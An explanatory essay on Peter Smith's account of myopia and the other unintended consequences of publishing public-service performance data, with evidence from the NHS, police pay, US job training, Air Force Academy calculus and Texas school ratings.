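# Myopia in performance measurement: Peter Smith's account and its parallel in AI

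## What did Peter Smith mean by myopia?

In performance measurement, myopia means concentrating on short-term issues at the expense of long-term aims, whose results will appear in the figures only years later, if at all. In 1995, Peter C. Smith, an economist at the University of York, listed it among eight unintended consequences of publishing performance data about public services. Researchers have since used his list to classify their findings in hospitals.

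Smith was writing about Britain, where governments of the 1980s and early 1990s published performance indicators for hospitals, schools and the police. A performance indicator is a number that people use to judge how well an organisation is doing, such as a waiting time or an average exam mark. A target is a level of an indicator that someone is expected to reach or rewarded for reaching. McGinnes and Elandy, in *Unintended Behavioural Consequences of Publishing Performance Data*, describe the usual reasoning, which was that rewards would motivate providers, "naming and shaming" would push the weak ones to improve, and the public would choose the best. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *Targets and Gaming in Health Care in England*, point out that Western reformers adopted this form of control just as the same basic system was collapsing in the Soviet Union.

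In *On the unintended consequences of publishing performance data in the public sector*, Smith (1995) wrote that most schemes for publishing such data rested on the assumption that they would bring efficiency and equity. Their harmful side effects had received much less attention, and he set out to identify them. He did not want governments to stop publishing, but he thought most schemes would fail unless their designers took the side effects seriously, because the thinking behind indicators relied on poor models of production and control.

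The model of production is roughly that of a factory. A typical indicator is a simple ratio of an output to an input, which works well enough when the output is easy to count, comes from one organisation and appears soon after the work. Smith complained that many public services meet none of these conditions: their outputs are hard to identify and measure, several organisations often produce them jointly, and many unfold over a long period. In the usual model of control, indicators are designed to reflect the organisation's objectives, and targets are set for those indicators. This does not account for managers, who know which numbers count and will change what they do accordingly.

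### The eight consequences

Smith and his York colleagues restated the list for the National Health Service (NHS) in two later papers, Goddard, Mannion and Smith (1998), in *The NHS Performance Framework*, and Goddard and Smith (2001), in *Performance Measurement in the New NHS*. Their definitions come to this:

- Tunnel vision: managers concentrate on what the indicators cover and neglect important work that the indicators leave out.
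- Suboptimization: staff pursue narrow local objectives at the expense of the organisation as a whole. A hospital that shortens its patients' stays to meet a target may simply pass work on to family doctors and social services.
- Myopia: managers concentrate on short-term issues and neglect long-term ones that may not affect the indicators for many years.
- Measure fixation: staff pursue success as measured rather than as intended. Some hospitals met a five-minute waiting target in their emergency departments by employing a "hello nurse", who merely made contact with each patient in time.
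- Misrepresentation: staff manipulate the data, by anything from creative accounting to fraud, so that reported behaviour differs from actual behaviour.
- Misinterpretation: readers of the data draw wrong conclusions, because it is hard to allow for everything else that influences a figure.
- Gaming: managers alter their behaviour to gain a strategic advantage, for example by holding back this year so that next year's target stays easy.
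- Ossification: the measurement scheme is so rigid that the organisation stops innovating or adapting. If officials judge a hospital on its rate of day surgery in gynaecology, the hospital has a reason to be slow in adopting techniques that need only an outpatient visit.

The 2001 version also has a ninth entry, complacency, for organisations that stop trying to improve because they compare adequately with others.

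Smith sorts the eight problems by cause, using the terms principal and agent. The principal (here the government, or the public behind it) sets the aims, and the agent (here the managers and staff) acts for the principal but may have other interests. He traces the first five to conflicts of goals and failures of measurement. The agent may want something different from the principal, the measurement scheme may diverge from the organisation's objectives, or nobody may be able to measure what matters.

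Smith attributes misinterpretation and gaming to the principal's inability to process the data correctly. His example shows why this applies to gaming, even though gaming is a deliberate act by the agent. A school manager who cuts costs this year may face a tougher target next year, and so has a reason not to try too hard. The manager can then blame local circumstances, and the principal often has no directly comparable evidence to challenge that explanation. A principal who fully understood the figures would see through the excuse. Smith attributes ossification to a different cause, the inability to respond to new circumstances.

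Myopia can come from either a conflict of goals or a failure of measurement. Managers who expect to move on in two years may not care much about what happens in ten. Others may care a great deal but have no way to show that they are doing the right thing, because the results do not exist yet. Someone trying to prevent myopia would want to know which cause they were dealing with, but the definition alone does not specify one.

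### Myopia and the police

In 1995 Smith described myopia as managers pursuing short-term targets at the expense of legitimate long-term objectives. By 1998 Goddard and colleagues had strengthened this to concentrating on the short term "to the exclusion of" long-term criteria, and had added that these criteria may "only show up in performance measures in many years' time". Read literally, the later wording would no longer cover a health authority that trimmed its prevention work by a tenth to meet this year's targets, because it had not excluded prevention altogether. The earlier wording seems the better guide, because the examples in all three papers are about the balance between present and future work, not about managers who ignore the future completely.

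Smith's main illustration was police pay. British governments had struggled to find a suitable way to reward police performance, and an influential report by an industrialist had proposed putting much more weight on measures such as the proportion of reported crimes that result in a prosecution. Smith cites it as the 1993 report of the Inquiry into Police Responsibilities and Rewards. The inquiry's chairman, Sir Patrick Sheehy, also chaired the tobacco group BAT Industries. According to Hansard (1992), the official record of Parliament, ministers had asked the inquiry to examine ranks, pay and conditions of service, and to seek rewards flexible enough to recognise responsibilities and performance.

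Smith objected that many of the measurable outcomes of police activity result from years of earlier work. Whether a burglary leads to a prosecution depends partly on what detectives do that month, but also on how well the force trained them and whether witnesses trust the police enough to talk. A chief constable cannot fix poor training or distrust in a single pay year.

Other parts of Sheehy's plan could have made the problem worse. The Independent's *The Sheehy Inquiry* lists fixed-term contracts for all officers and bonuses of up to 30 per cent for chief constables among the main proposals, and quotes Sheehy's aim of ending a culture of "jobs for life". Smith wanted schemes that encouraged staff to take a long-term view of their careers. There may have been good reasons for fixed terms, but officers who might leave the force within ten years have less reason to do work that takes that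 long to show results.

The government did not adopt the plan as it stood. Ceefax's *Response to Sheehy Recommendations* (1993), a page from the BBC's teletext news service, reports that the Home Secretary, Michael Howard, agreed to performance-related pay "in principle" but rejected Sheehy's formula for assessing it. He also kept fixed-term appointments for chief officers but ruled them out below the rank of superintendent. The police case is therefore an argument about what a scheme would probably do, not evidence that police forces became myopic. Smith's case against the proposal does not depend on such evidence.

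### Two problems with time

The police example involves two difficulties, both of which Goddard and colleagues describe for health care. First, a hospital's current results may be the product of years of activity, so it is a mistake to credit or blame the present managers for all of them. Second, current work affects future figures, which are not yet available. A programme that prevents disease in fifteen years' time adds to this year's costs without improving this year's outcomes.

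These two problems do different kinds of harm. When today's figures reflect past work, the harm is mainly unfairness. A new chief constable takes over a well-run force and collects a bonus for a predecessor's work, or takes over a badly run one and suffers for it. That alone would not make anyone neglect the future, since a manager cannot change the past. The delay between today's work and its results does distort behaviour, because effort spent on the future brings no reward now and takes time away from effort that does. The two problems also interact, because when figures lag several years behind the work, the person who does it can expect a successor to get the credit.

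A family doctor's practice gives a way of telling myopia from tunnel vision and measure fixation, which people easily confuse with it. Suppose that health officials watch two numbers: what the practice spends on drugs each year, and the share of its prescriptions that are for generic (unbranded) medicines. The practice could go wrong in several ways:

- It holds back on Zyban, a drug that helps people stop smoking, because it is expensive this year and the better health and the savings come later. This is myopia. Goddard and Smith use the same drug as an example.
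- It works hard on the generic share and neglects other worthwhile changes in its prescribing that no indicator covers. This is tunnel vision, and it too is close to an example that Goddard and Smith give.
- It writes extra prescriptions for cheap generics that patients do not need. The share goes up and nobody is better off. This (an invented case) would be measure fixation.

The three cases differ in what the officials would learn by waiting. After ten or twenty years, the neglect of smoking would probably show up in figures for lung cancer and heart disease, and the officials could see the harm done by saving money on Zyban. Waiting would not expose the tunnel vision, because nobody is collecting the relevant numbers or plans to. The practice that prescribes unnecessary generics has already missed the aim, and a doctor who read through its prescriptions could see that today.

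Goddard and Smith acknowledge that the categories may overlap and interact. If nobody ever measures the long-term result, myopia is hard to tell from tunnel vision. One of Smith's own cases could also fit more than one category. Managers in local benefit offices resisted a new system for collecting claimants' details, because retraining staff threatened their targets for settling claims quickly. Smith treats this as suboptimization, with the local office putting its own targets ahead of the wider organisation's interests. It could also reasonably be called myopia, because the managers were protecting this year's figures from a change that would take time to produce benefits.

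### How the list differs from Goodhart's law

People who write about the side effects of targets often cite Goodhart's law, which is older than Smith's list and much better known. Charles Goodhart formulated it in 1975, when he was an adviser at the Bank of England. Central banks wanted to control inflation but could not do so directly, so each chose a measure of the money supply that had kept a stable relationship with nominal incomes, and set targets for that. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, often most severely for the measure a country had chosen. Central Banking's *Lifetime achievement* quotes Goodhart's wording: "Any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." In a first-person account reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), he calls this a humorous, throwaway line, based on limited observation rather than deeper analysis.

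The best-known version of Goodhart's remark is from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She was discussing the audit of British universities in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), and took the idea from the accounting scholar Keith Hoskin. She left out the statistics and made the remark a general rule about management.

Both wordings of Goodhart's law describe what happens to the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, define a Goodhart effect more precisely as the collapse, caused by optimization, of the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal. Smith's list covers damage to the service and to people's understanding of it. Sometimes both kinds of damage occur together. Once a hospital employs a hello nurse, its waiting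 time no longer shows how soon patients get care, and the service has probably wasted money as well. But misinterpretation can occur even when nobody has put pressure on the measure.

Campbell's law, which Manheim and Garrabrant quote alongside Goodhart's, is closer to Smith's account than Goodhart's is. The American psychologist Donald Campbell warned that using a social indicator for decisions would corrupt the indicator and also "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Smith was trying to classify this second kind of harm, which Campbell did not divide into types.

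Whether myopia counts as a case of Goodhart's law depends on what the indicator was for. Suppose officials use the share of crimes leading to prosecution as a proxy for public safety over the next twenty years. If police forces chase prosecutions and neglect slower work, the proxy may well stop tracking safety, as Goodhart would expect. But officials may also want prosecutions for their own sake. In that case the indicator can still measure prosecutions accurately while the force's long-term work gets worse, and an auditor who checked only the figure's accuracy would miss the decline.

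## Why would a short-term target damage a long-term aim?

A short-term target can damage a long-term aim even if nobody lies or slacks, because it changes which work pays. The argument runs as follows:

1. Managers have limited money, staff and attention, so more of one kind of work means less of another.
2. The indicator counts only results that arrive this year.
3. The manager's pay, job or reputation depends on the figure.
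4. The manager may leave before the later results arrive.
5. The manager therefore moves effort from slow work to quick work, even where the slow work would do more good in total.

### An invented example

Suppose a health authority can spend its money on treatment or prevention (the numbers here are invented). A unit of money spent on treatment yields one unit of health in the same year. A unit spent on prevention yields nothing for two years and then 0.3 units a year for the next ten. Prevention therefore yields 3 units in total, three times as much as treatment.

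Some real estimates have a similar ratio. *Payment mechanisms to improve prevention spending in health care settings* (Holdroyd, Ghanchi and colleagues, 2026) cites English data in which one extra year of life in full health costs £3,800 through public health spending and £13,500 through healthcare spending. It also cites research in which most of the benefits of public health spending appeared within five years. In the invented example, less than a third appear by then, so its delay may be somewhat long.

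Now suppose officials judge the authority's manager on each year's health total. A manager who spends a unit on prevention in year 1 and leaves after year 5 gets credit for three years of benefits, or 0.9 units. Spending it on treatment would have earned a credit of 1 unit. Staying a sixth year raises the credit for prevention to 1.2 units, so the manager gains more from prevention than from treatment only by staying at least six years.

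That applies to money spent in the first year, and the wait starts again with each new budget. A manager with a ten-year term gains from prevention in the first five budgets, because money spent in year 5 still returns 1.2 before the term ends, while money spent in year 6 returns only 0.9. However long the term, a manager who looks only at the figures will spend the last five budgets on treatment.

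A manager who intends to stay risks being replaced before the benefits of prevention appear. If the authority moves one unit a year from treatment to prevention and keeps doing so, its health total in each of the first two years is 1 unit lower than it would otherwise have been. The total is still 0.1 lower in the fifth year, but it is 0.2 higher in the sixth and 2 higher from the twelfth. Officials who saw only the annual totals would see five poor years in a row and might well replace the manager before the sixth.

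### When the argument fails

Sometimes short-term and long-term results improve together. A health authority that vaccinates elderly people against flu can expect fewer hospital admissions the same winter, so a target to reduce winter admissions would encourage that kind of prevention.

The principal may also consider more than the indicator. Officials who knew why the health total had dipped would have no reason to punish the manager for it. Goddard and colleagues found something similar in the NHS, where regional officials were relaxed about poor annual finances at some hospital trusts because a longer-term plan was in place.

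Finally, staff may care about the aim itself. A doctor who wants patients to live longer may prescribe Zyban regardless of the effect on this year's budget. Such concern probably weakens a target's effect more often than it eliminates it, since a manager who cares about prevention may also care about keeping their job.

### Paying only for measurable work

Four years before Smith's article, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) published a formal version of the argument in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. They studied an agent with several tasks, only some of which the principal can measure. They began with a dispute about paying American teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents preferred a fixed wage because they expected teachers to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills in the tests.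 The usual economic models gave the agent a single task and so could not represent this concern, but Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that the opponents could be right.

Their simplest proof is about a builder remodeling a house. The owner can measure whether the job finishes on time, but not how much care the builder takes, and a job done without care is worthless. The proof assumes the builder will do a certain amount of work without a bonus and does not mind how that work is divided. For a fixed fee, the builder does that amount and divides it as the owner asks. If the owner adds even a small bonus for finishing on time, every hour spent on care costs the builder money, so the builder spends no time on it. The fixed fee is therefore the better contract, even if the builder does not mind risk.

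This result is so stark because the builder can swap hours freely between the tasks and has no preference of their own. Holmstrom and Milgrom also give a more general formula. If the principal can measure one task exactly and the other not at all, the best bonus per unit of measured work is

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

Here B₁ is the value to the principal of a little more measured work, and B₂ is the value of a little more unmeasured work. C₁₂ and C₂₂ describe how the agent's burden grows with the two tasks, and the ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of unmeasured work the agent drops for each extra unit of measured work. The best bonus is therefore the value of the extra measured work minus the value of the unmeasured work it displaces. If the measure is noisy and the agent dislikes risk, the bonus should be smaller still.

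In the invented example, treatment is worth 1 and prevention 3. If each extra unit of treatment displaces a tenth of a unit of prevention, the best bonus for treatment is 1 − 0.3, or 0.7, so treatment should still be rewarded, but less. If it displaces a third of a unit, the best bonus is zero, and beyond that any bonus does more harm than good. If the two kinds of work make each other easier, extra treatment increases prevention, and the bonus should be higher than 1. The harm from a short-term target thus depends on how much long-term work it displaces, which only evidence from the particular service can show.

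This model has no long term because the agent chooses only once. Holmstrom and Milgrom consider it best suited to pay over a month, a quarter or perhaps a year. Prevention fits the model because a contract for this year cannot measure what will happen in year 3. Work that nobody will ever measure fits equally well, so the model explains tunnel vision as much as myopia.

Holmstrom and Milgrom come closer to describing myopia when they discuss assets whose value is hard to measure, such as machines and customers' goodwill. They argue that a firm should keep short-term rewards weak for employees who look after its assets. Fast-food chains seemed to do this. Managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit bonus for sales or profit, while franchisees, who own the long-term value of their outlets, kept at least 90 per cent of their sales. Strong short-term rewards are safer for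 franchisees because they bear the loss if they run down the restaurant to raise this year's takings.

Medicine offers some evidence for this. Under capitation, a practice receives a fixed sum for each patient, however much care it provides, whereas under fee-for-service it is paid for each item of care. Holdroyd and colleagues cite a Canadian study in which patients under capitation were more likely to get diabetes monitoring and three kinds of cancer screening. The evidence is observational, and a practice under capitation also saves money when its patients stay healthy, so weak short-term rewards may be only part of the explanation. Holdroyd and colleagues add that capitation needs enough funding, because when money is short, urgent care tends to displace prevention even under capitation.

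### Process measures

Smith proposed several remedies for myopia. One was to judge a health department on vaccination rates instead of the number of disease cases. Vaccination rates are a process measure, which records an activity that ought to produce the result, while case numbers are an outcome measure, which records the result itself.

This works well in the invented example. If officials credit the authority with more than 1 unit this year for each unit it spends on prevention, prevention becomes the better choice even for a manager who is leaving in December. But someone has to decide how much credit to give. Suppose the programme actually yields 0.05 units a year for ten years, half a unit in all. The authority would keep earning credit for work that did less good than treatment, and the outcome figures would not show this for years.

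Smith warned that process measures could have harmful consequences other than myopia, and examples have since appeared in vaccination. Paying for vaccination does seem to raise the rate. Holdroyd and colleagues cite a systematic review in which pay-for-performance improved childhood immunisation by 27 per cent compared with capitation or salaries. In Britain, however, a large scheme that paid family doctors on 76 indicators, mostly of preventive care, was associated with worse care for conditions that the scheme left out. After Scotland dropped the scheme, performance fell on three quarters of the indicators that had carried payments. The reviewers take this as a sign that the scheme had not changed practice permanently, though it also suggests that the payments had some effect.

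Staff can also inflate a process measure. *Estimation of Ethiopia's immunization coverage* (Pond, Bekele and colleagues, 2021) compared official figures for a standard childhood vaccine with household surveys. For 2010, the official rate was 86 per cent and the survey rate was 36 per cent. Over about six years, the vaccine alliance Gavi had awarded Ethiopia $13.96 million for steady rises in the number of children reported as vaccinated. Health officials in every region described false reporting and attributed it to a desire for recognition and promotion.

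The surveys were unreliable too. For 595 children in a later survey, clinic records gave a vaccination rate of 78 per cent and their carers' memories gave 47 per cent, so the true rate in 2010 was probably somewhere between the two published figures. *Has Gavi lived up to its promise?* used household surveys to check for inflated counts across many countries, and still found a rise of about 8 percentage points in the countries eligible for Gavi's support. That support probably got more children vaccinated, even if the payments also gave officials a reason to exaggerate.

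### Longer careers

The long careers that Smith favoured help in the invented example, but the benefit grows slowly as the term lengthens. A manager with a five-year term has no reason to fund prevention. A manager with a six-year term has a reason to fund it in one budget, and a manager with a ten-year term has a reason in five.

A long-term target with a fixed deadline still has a problem in its final years. *CEO Horizon, Optimal Pay Duration, and the Escalation of Short-Termism*, a theoretical paper, similarly finds that chief executives manipulate results most in their last years if their performance pay stays constant throughout their term. Goddard and Smith suggested that the government's ten-year target for deaths from major diseases might offset myopia, but noted that even ten years would favour acute care over prevention. With the invented numbers, treatment contributes more than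 prevention to a ten-year total from the sixth year onwards.

Smith pointed out that long careers also make gaming more worthwhile. Good results bring tougher targets, so someone with ten years left in a job has more reason to keep those targets low than someone who is about to leave. Basing future targets on current results is known as the ratchet principle, and Weitzman (1980) modelled this trade-off mathematically in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*.

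Smith may have overestimated this danger, at least for senior managers. *The Ratchet Effect* draws on nine annual surveys from 2011 to 2019 and confirms that targets rose after good performance. Yet managers who had done well tended to find their next target easier, especially where their employers could credibly make long-term commitments, so they had little to gain from holding back.

Smith's remedy for gaming, benchmarks that do not depend on an organisation's own past performance, could make myopia worse. In the experiment reported in *The Influence of Target Setting on Employees' Investment Behavior*, participants divided their time between producing output now and investing in later productivity. As the end approached, those whose targets rose for outside reasons cut their investment, while those whose targets depended on their own past results kept investing, probably because extra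 output now would have raised their next target. One laboratory task is weak evidence about hospitals, but it suggests that a government can't simply combine the remedies for gaming and myopia.

### Smith's general strategies

Smith recommended four further strategies for almost any scheme: involve staff at all levels, use the indicators flexibly, try to quantify every objective, and keep the scheme under constant review.

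Involving staff would help in the invented example, because the people who run the prevention programme could warn officials that no results will show before year 3. Using the measures flexibly would let officials act on the warning. Some evidence for this comes from business, where non-financial measures, such as customer satisfaction, are a popular remedy for short-term thinking. *Performance Measures and Short-Termism* (Marginson, McAulay and colleagues, 2009) reports a survey of 100 senior managers at a telecommunications company. Managers who used such measures to check performance against fixed standards were more inclined to sacrifice the long term, while those who used them to prompt discussion were less inclined to do so. A survey of one firm cannot show whether the way managers used the measures came before their short-term thinking or after it, but the result fits Smith's advice.

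Constant review of the measures is risky because a review in year 2 would show only the costs of prevention. A manager who expects officials to change the measures before year 6 cannot count on any credit for prevention. Goddard and Smith accept that frequent changes would also make it hard to track progress over time.

Quantifying every objective is the most doubtful of the four. If officials could measure the future benefits of prevention accurately, they could reward them alongside treatment and the problem would largely disappear. But Smith wanted every objective quantified, "however crudely". A crude measure that is noisy but right on average still directs effort toward the aim, whereas one that staff can raise without serving the aim, such as an unchecked count of vaccinations, creates a new problem. Having many indicators can also waste time. One NHS finance director told Goddard and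 colleagues that nobody could do well on all of them, so people would try to discover which was the "real" one. Smith's remedies also include keeping the number of indicators small, which is hard to reconcile with quantifying everything.

But Smith advised quantifying everything on the condition that the measurement scheme is a central means of control. The alternative was to make the scheme less important and rely on values that staff share with the organisation, which he called "clan" control and said the NHS had used for many years. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model supports him, since weaker rewards for measurable work leave more room for other work. They also suggest giving the two kinds of work to different people. A separate prevention agency with its own budget would not have to compete with this year's operations for money, although some preventive work, such as a family doctor's advice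 to a patient who smokes, is hard to split off.

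## Does it happen in public services?

Staff in public services often complain that their indicators are too short-term, but there is much less evidence that these indicators left anyone worse off years later. Complaints and later results should be examined separately, because a manager who resents a yearly target may not be neglecting anything, and managers can also neglect the future without noticing.

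### What staff report

Smith had looked for such effects in NHS maternity services before he published his list. His 1993 case study examined a long-established indicator, the perinatal mortality rate, which counts stillbirths and deaths in the first week of life. According to Goddard and colleagues' summary, managers were concentrating on this rate at the expense of other aspects of care and giving long-term outcomes less attention than before. There was also some suggestion that the definition, which left out the first 28 weeks of pregnancy, had influenced doctors' reports of when a death occurred.

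Perinatal mortality is an important outcome measure, but it is still short-term. A baby who survives with a lasting disability counts the same as one who survives in good health. Smith's finding is about where managers put their attention, and does not show that children's health suffered. He did not conclude that the NHS should abandon performance review, and thought much depended on the style in which officials applied it.

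Goddard and colleagues later carried out 41 interviews about eight NHS trusts, the bodies that ran hospitals, with chief executives, medical directors, nurse managers, junior doctors, and officials who bought or oversaw the trusts' services. Interviewees generally felt that many indicators were short-term. One chief executive said that others had treated the trust "like lepers" for failing to balance its books in a single year, whereas a private firm going through major change would measure its progress against a five-year plan. Another, who had recently taken over a poorly performing trust, said of their predecessor, "The last guy got out of here before it hit the fan."

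That remark fits the argument about managers who leave before the results arrive, but new chief executives have an obvious reason to blame their predecessors. Most interviewees were fairly optimistic. They sometimes felt pushed to meet short-term targets, such as cuts in management costs, but there was some recognition that a poor year was acceptable if it led to something better.

Their accounts of other problems were more concrete. To shorten a waiting list cheaply, staff might treat all the cataract patients and leave people who needed more expensive operations waiting. Some patients were put on a "pending list", where they waited to join the waiting list. Goddard and colleagues give no comparable example of a trust cutting a long-term programme to meet a target.

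The NHS does seem to plan for the short term, but performance indicators may not be the main cause. For *Planning ahead in public health?* (2008), Taylor-Robinson, Milton and colleagues interviewed 33 people involved in decisions about heart disease, mostly in the NHS and government. The interviewees most often gave planning horizons of one to three years, and many thought this too short. Some blamed targets, but the most prominent explanations were the four-year political cycle, the need to balance the budget every year and the frequent reorganisation of the health service. One finance director wanted results to show quickly "because in two years' time we'll probably be reorganised".

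Balancing the books is itself a yearly target, so Smith's explanation covers part of this. Elections and reorganisations would remain even if nobody published an indicator, as would the preference for evidence from randomised trials, which the interviewees also mentioned. Most trials are short, so a health service that insists on them will tend to favour treatments that work quickly. Taylor-Robinson and colleagues caution that the interviewees may have been spreading the blame in all these explanations, since they mostly pointed to forces outside their control.

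The telecommunications survey by Marginson and colleagues linked short-term thinking to the use of non-financial measures. This business research raises a similar doubt about financial measures, which people often blame for short-term thinking.

### How often researchers find myopia

Myopia does not come up very often in research compared with the other problems on Smith's list. Li and Evans (2022), in *Incentivizing performance in health care*, reviewed 41 papers on the unintended consequences of managing health services by performance. Their table lists 17 papers for tunnel vision, 16 for gaming and 12 for measure fixation, but only 6 for myopia. These counts are only a rough guide to how often each problem happens, because the review included theoretical papers as well as empirical ones.

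Li and Evans also analysed interviews with 147 people involved in cancer and kidney care in Ontario, Canada. An agency there sets indicators and targets for regional hospital networks, ranks the networks and can withdraw some of their funding. The interviewees complained most about paperwork, and Li and Evans found "very few examples" of myopia. Only one interview question was about unintended negative consequences, and 59 of the interviewees worked for the agency.

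Myopia may really be rare, but it is also harder to see than most of the other problems. Some people in Ontario suspected hospitals of changing recorded referral dates to make waits look shorter, which a colleague might notice within weeks. But nobody can identify the patient who will fall ill in fifteen years because a clinic neglected prevention. Interviews therefore probably understate myopia, though it is hard to say by how much.

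*The Consequences of Performance Measurement Systems in Multilevel Governance Health Systems* (Rotondo, Giovanelli and colleagues, 2026) seems to give a very different picture. It found myopia at all three levels of Italy's health service: between the state and the regions, between the regions and healthcare organisations, and between those organisations and their staff. The study included 13 interviews with senior figures and four focus groups with 30 professionals in each.

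But Rotondo and colleagues define myopia differently, as the inability of indicators to measure and encourage medium- and long-term performance. Within organisations, their definition also covers a lack of feedback to staff about past results and future plans. Smith used the word for something managers do, whereas most of this definition describes a fault in the indicators. An indicator can have this fault even when managers ignore it and plan for the long term.

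The Italian and Canadian results can't safely be compared, because the two studies define myopia differently. Li and Evans define it as excessive concentration on short-term targets, which is close to Smith's meaning. Their few examples and the Italian finding of myopia at every level could therefore both be correct even if managers in the two countries behaved the same way. The eight British trusts where staff were interviewed would be a clear case of myopia under the Italian definition, because staff generally agreed that the indicators were short-term, but they are a doubtful case under Smith's, because most interviewees thought that longer-term plans could survive a bad year.

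A mark in the Italian table also does not mean that a problem is common. Rotondo and colleagues mark overcompensation (incentive payments larger than necessary) at all three levels, but describe it as "virtually non-existent".

### Job training in the United States

Improvement in the indicators cannot settle whether myopia occurs either. Goddard and colleagues point out that the British government cited shorter waits for hospital admission as evidence that its Patient's Charter had succeeded, but those waits were the main thing the Charter measured. A better test compares a short-term measure with later results that people care about.

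Economists have done this for training programmes under the Job Training Partnership Act, an American law of the 1980s. Officials judged the training centres on how people were doing soon after they left: whether they had a job on leaving and 13 weeks later, and how much they were earning. Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2011), in *Do Short-Run Performance Measures Predict Long-Run Impacts?*, asked whether these figures predicted how much the training helped people in the longer run. (This Smith is Jeffrey Smith, not Peter.)

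They used data from an experiment at 16 of the more than 600 centres. The experimenters had randomly divided accepted applicants into a group that could enter the programme and a group that had to stay out for 18 months. The difference between the two groups' later earnings shows the programme's impact. The comparison is needed because someone who would have found a job anyway improves a centre's figures even if the training didn't help them.

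An experiment cannot measure a programme's impact on any one person, so Heckman and colleagues compared 43 subgroups, defined by characteristics such as age, education and recent work. If the short-term measures predicted impact well, the subgroups that did well on them should also have gained most from the programme after 18 and 30 months.

Better short-term results mostly did not go with larger later impacts. Heckman and colleagues estimated 32 relationships between a short-term measure and a later impact, and 20 were negative, though few were statistically significant. Among women, for example, each extra dollar of average hourly wage on leaving the programme went with an 18-month earnings gain $578 smaller. The employment measures did somewhat better for men. No measure explained more than about an eighth of the variation in impact between subgroups.

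Of the six other studies that Heckman and colleagues review, four reached similar conclusions and two had mixed results. One of the four concerned the Job Corps, a training programme for young people. Centres that had ranked in the top third nationally for three years running did not have systematically larger effects on their trainees over four years than centres in the bottom third. The most favourable of the six studies concerned a scheme that trained welfare recipients only as home health aides. Heckman and colleagues suggest that few of these trainees went on to further education or training. Short-term figures can mislead when people do go on to study, because someone who starts college after a course may have no job 13 weeks later but still earn more in the end.

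Staff at the centres did respond to the standards, according to *Lessons for Advancing Future Performance Standards Systems*, the closing chapter of the same book. So the scheme probably directed effort towards figures that had little to do with its purpose. But trainees may not have lost much. Staff could improve the figures by "cream skimming", or admitting the applicants most likely to find work, and Heckman and colleagues found little sign that this made the programme less effective overall. Choosing people by a measure unrelated to how much they benefit is about as good as choosing them at random.

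Staff may have done more harm by changing the kind of help they gave, which the subgroup comparison could easily miss. Heckman and colleagues illustrate this with invented numbers. Suppose that, for one group of trainees, classroom training has a long-term impact of 100 and a short-term score of 20, while help with looking for a job has an impact of 40 and a score of 40. Staff who aim for the highest score will give this group help with job search, which lowers the long-term impact by 60. This would be myopia in Smith's sense. But researchers who later studied the group would find nobody in it receiving classroom training, so they could not detect the loss.

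The method could also miss a benefit. If the standards made staff work harder for everybody, all the subgroups would gain and the differences between them would stay the same. To measure either effect, researchers would need similar centres without the standards.

### Calculus at the Air Force Academy

At universities, researchers can compare a professor's immediate results with what students can do later. But students usually choose their professors, so a good result may only mean that a professor attracted good students. The US Air Force Academy avoids this problem by assigning students to professors at random in its compulsory courses. *Does Professor Quality Matter?* (2010), by Carrell and West, uses the academy's records on 10,534 students who attended between 2000 and 2007.

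They concentrated on the introductory calculus course. All its professors taught from the same syllabus, their students took the same exams, and the professors divided the marking by question, so a lenient professor could do little to raise the marks of one class. Students then had to take further courses that relied on calculus, including physics and engineering, even if they had disliked the first one. Carrell and West could therefore estimate how much each calculus professor improved students' marks, both in calculus and in the later courses.

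Professors whose students did best in calculus tended to have students who did worse afterwards. Carrell and West ranked the professors by two estimates, one for results in calculus and one for later results. The correlation between the rankings was −0.68, where −1 would mean exactly opposite orders. The professor who ranked last for later results was seventh best for calculus results and sixth best in the students' evaluations.

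The headline correlation probably overstates the conflict. Carrell and West also estimated directly how professors' effects on marks in their own course and in later courses vary together. Those estimates imply a correlation of about −0.15, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The rankings depend on adjusted estimates for individual professors, so the weaker correlation seems safer to rely on. The effects are also small. A professor one standard deviation better than average raised students' calculus marks by about 5 per cent of a standard deviation, and effects on later marks were about the same size.

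The evidence on professors' experience is clearer. Students whose calculus professors had taught for more than three years did significantly worse in calculus than students of less experienced professors, but significantly better in later courses. Student evaluations were higher for professors whose students did well in calculus and lower for those whose students did well later. A university that promoted professors on either calculus exam results or evaluations might therefore favour those whose students do worse in later courses.

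This is good evidence that a short-term measure can mislead, but it is not evidence that rewards made anybody teach badly, because Carrell and West did not compare professors under different incentives. They can only speculate about the cause. Professors saw the exam in advance, and the less experienced ones may have kept more closely to its contents. Students who got disappointing marks in calculus may also have worked harder afterwards, which would make their later results a weaker measure of the teaching.

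### School ratings in Texas

The Texas evidence comes closer to testing Smith's claim, because the pressure on schools varied. In the 1990s the state rated each high school by the share of its tenth-grade students, aged about 15 or 16, who passed exams in maths, reading and writing. Local newspapers published the ratings, and a school rated "Low-Performing" could face layoffs or closure. To avoid that rating in 1995, a school needed at least 25 per cent of its students to pass each exam. The requirement then rose by five percentage points a year, reaching 50 per cent in 2000. It also applied separately to ethnic groups and poorer students.

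Because the standard was rising, the same school might be safe one year and at risk the next. In *School Accountability, Postsecondary Attainment, and Earnings*, Deming, Cohodes and colleagues (2016) estimated this risk for five successive year groups and compared year groups within the same school. They then used state records to follow the students into college and work.

The pressure helped students in schools that risked the lowest rating. They scored higher in maths and took more maths courses, including courses beyond tenth-grade level. They were also more likely to complete a four-year degree, and at 25 they earned about 1 per cent more. Nearly all the benefit went to students who had been doing badly in eighth grade. The maths needed to pass the exam was apparently useful later, so schools could improve short-term results and students' long-term prospects with the same work.

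Pressure to earn a high rating had no such benefit. Deming and colleagues found no improvement in test scores in schools close to being rated "Recognized", the second-highest grade. The weakest students in these schools took fewer maths courses, got less education and earned less as adults. This was probably because the schools classified more of them as needing special education, which kept their results out of the rating.

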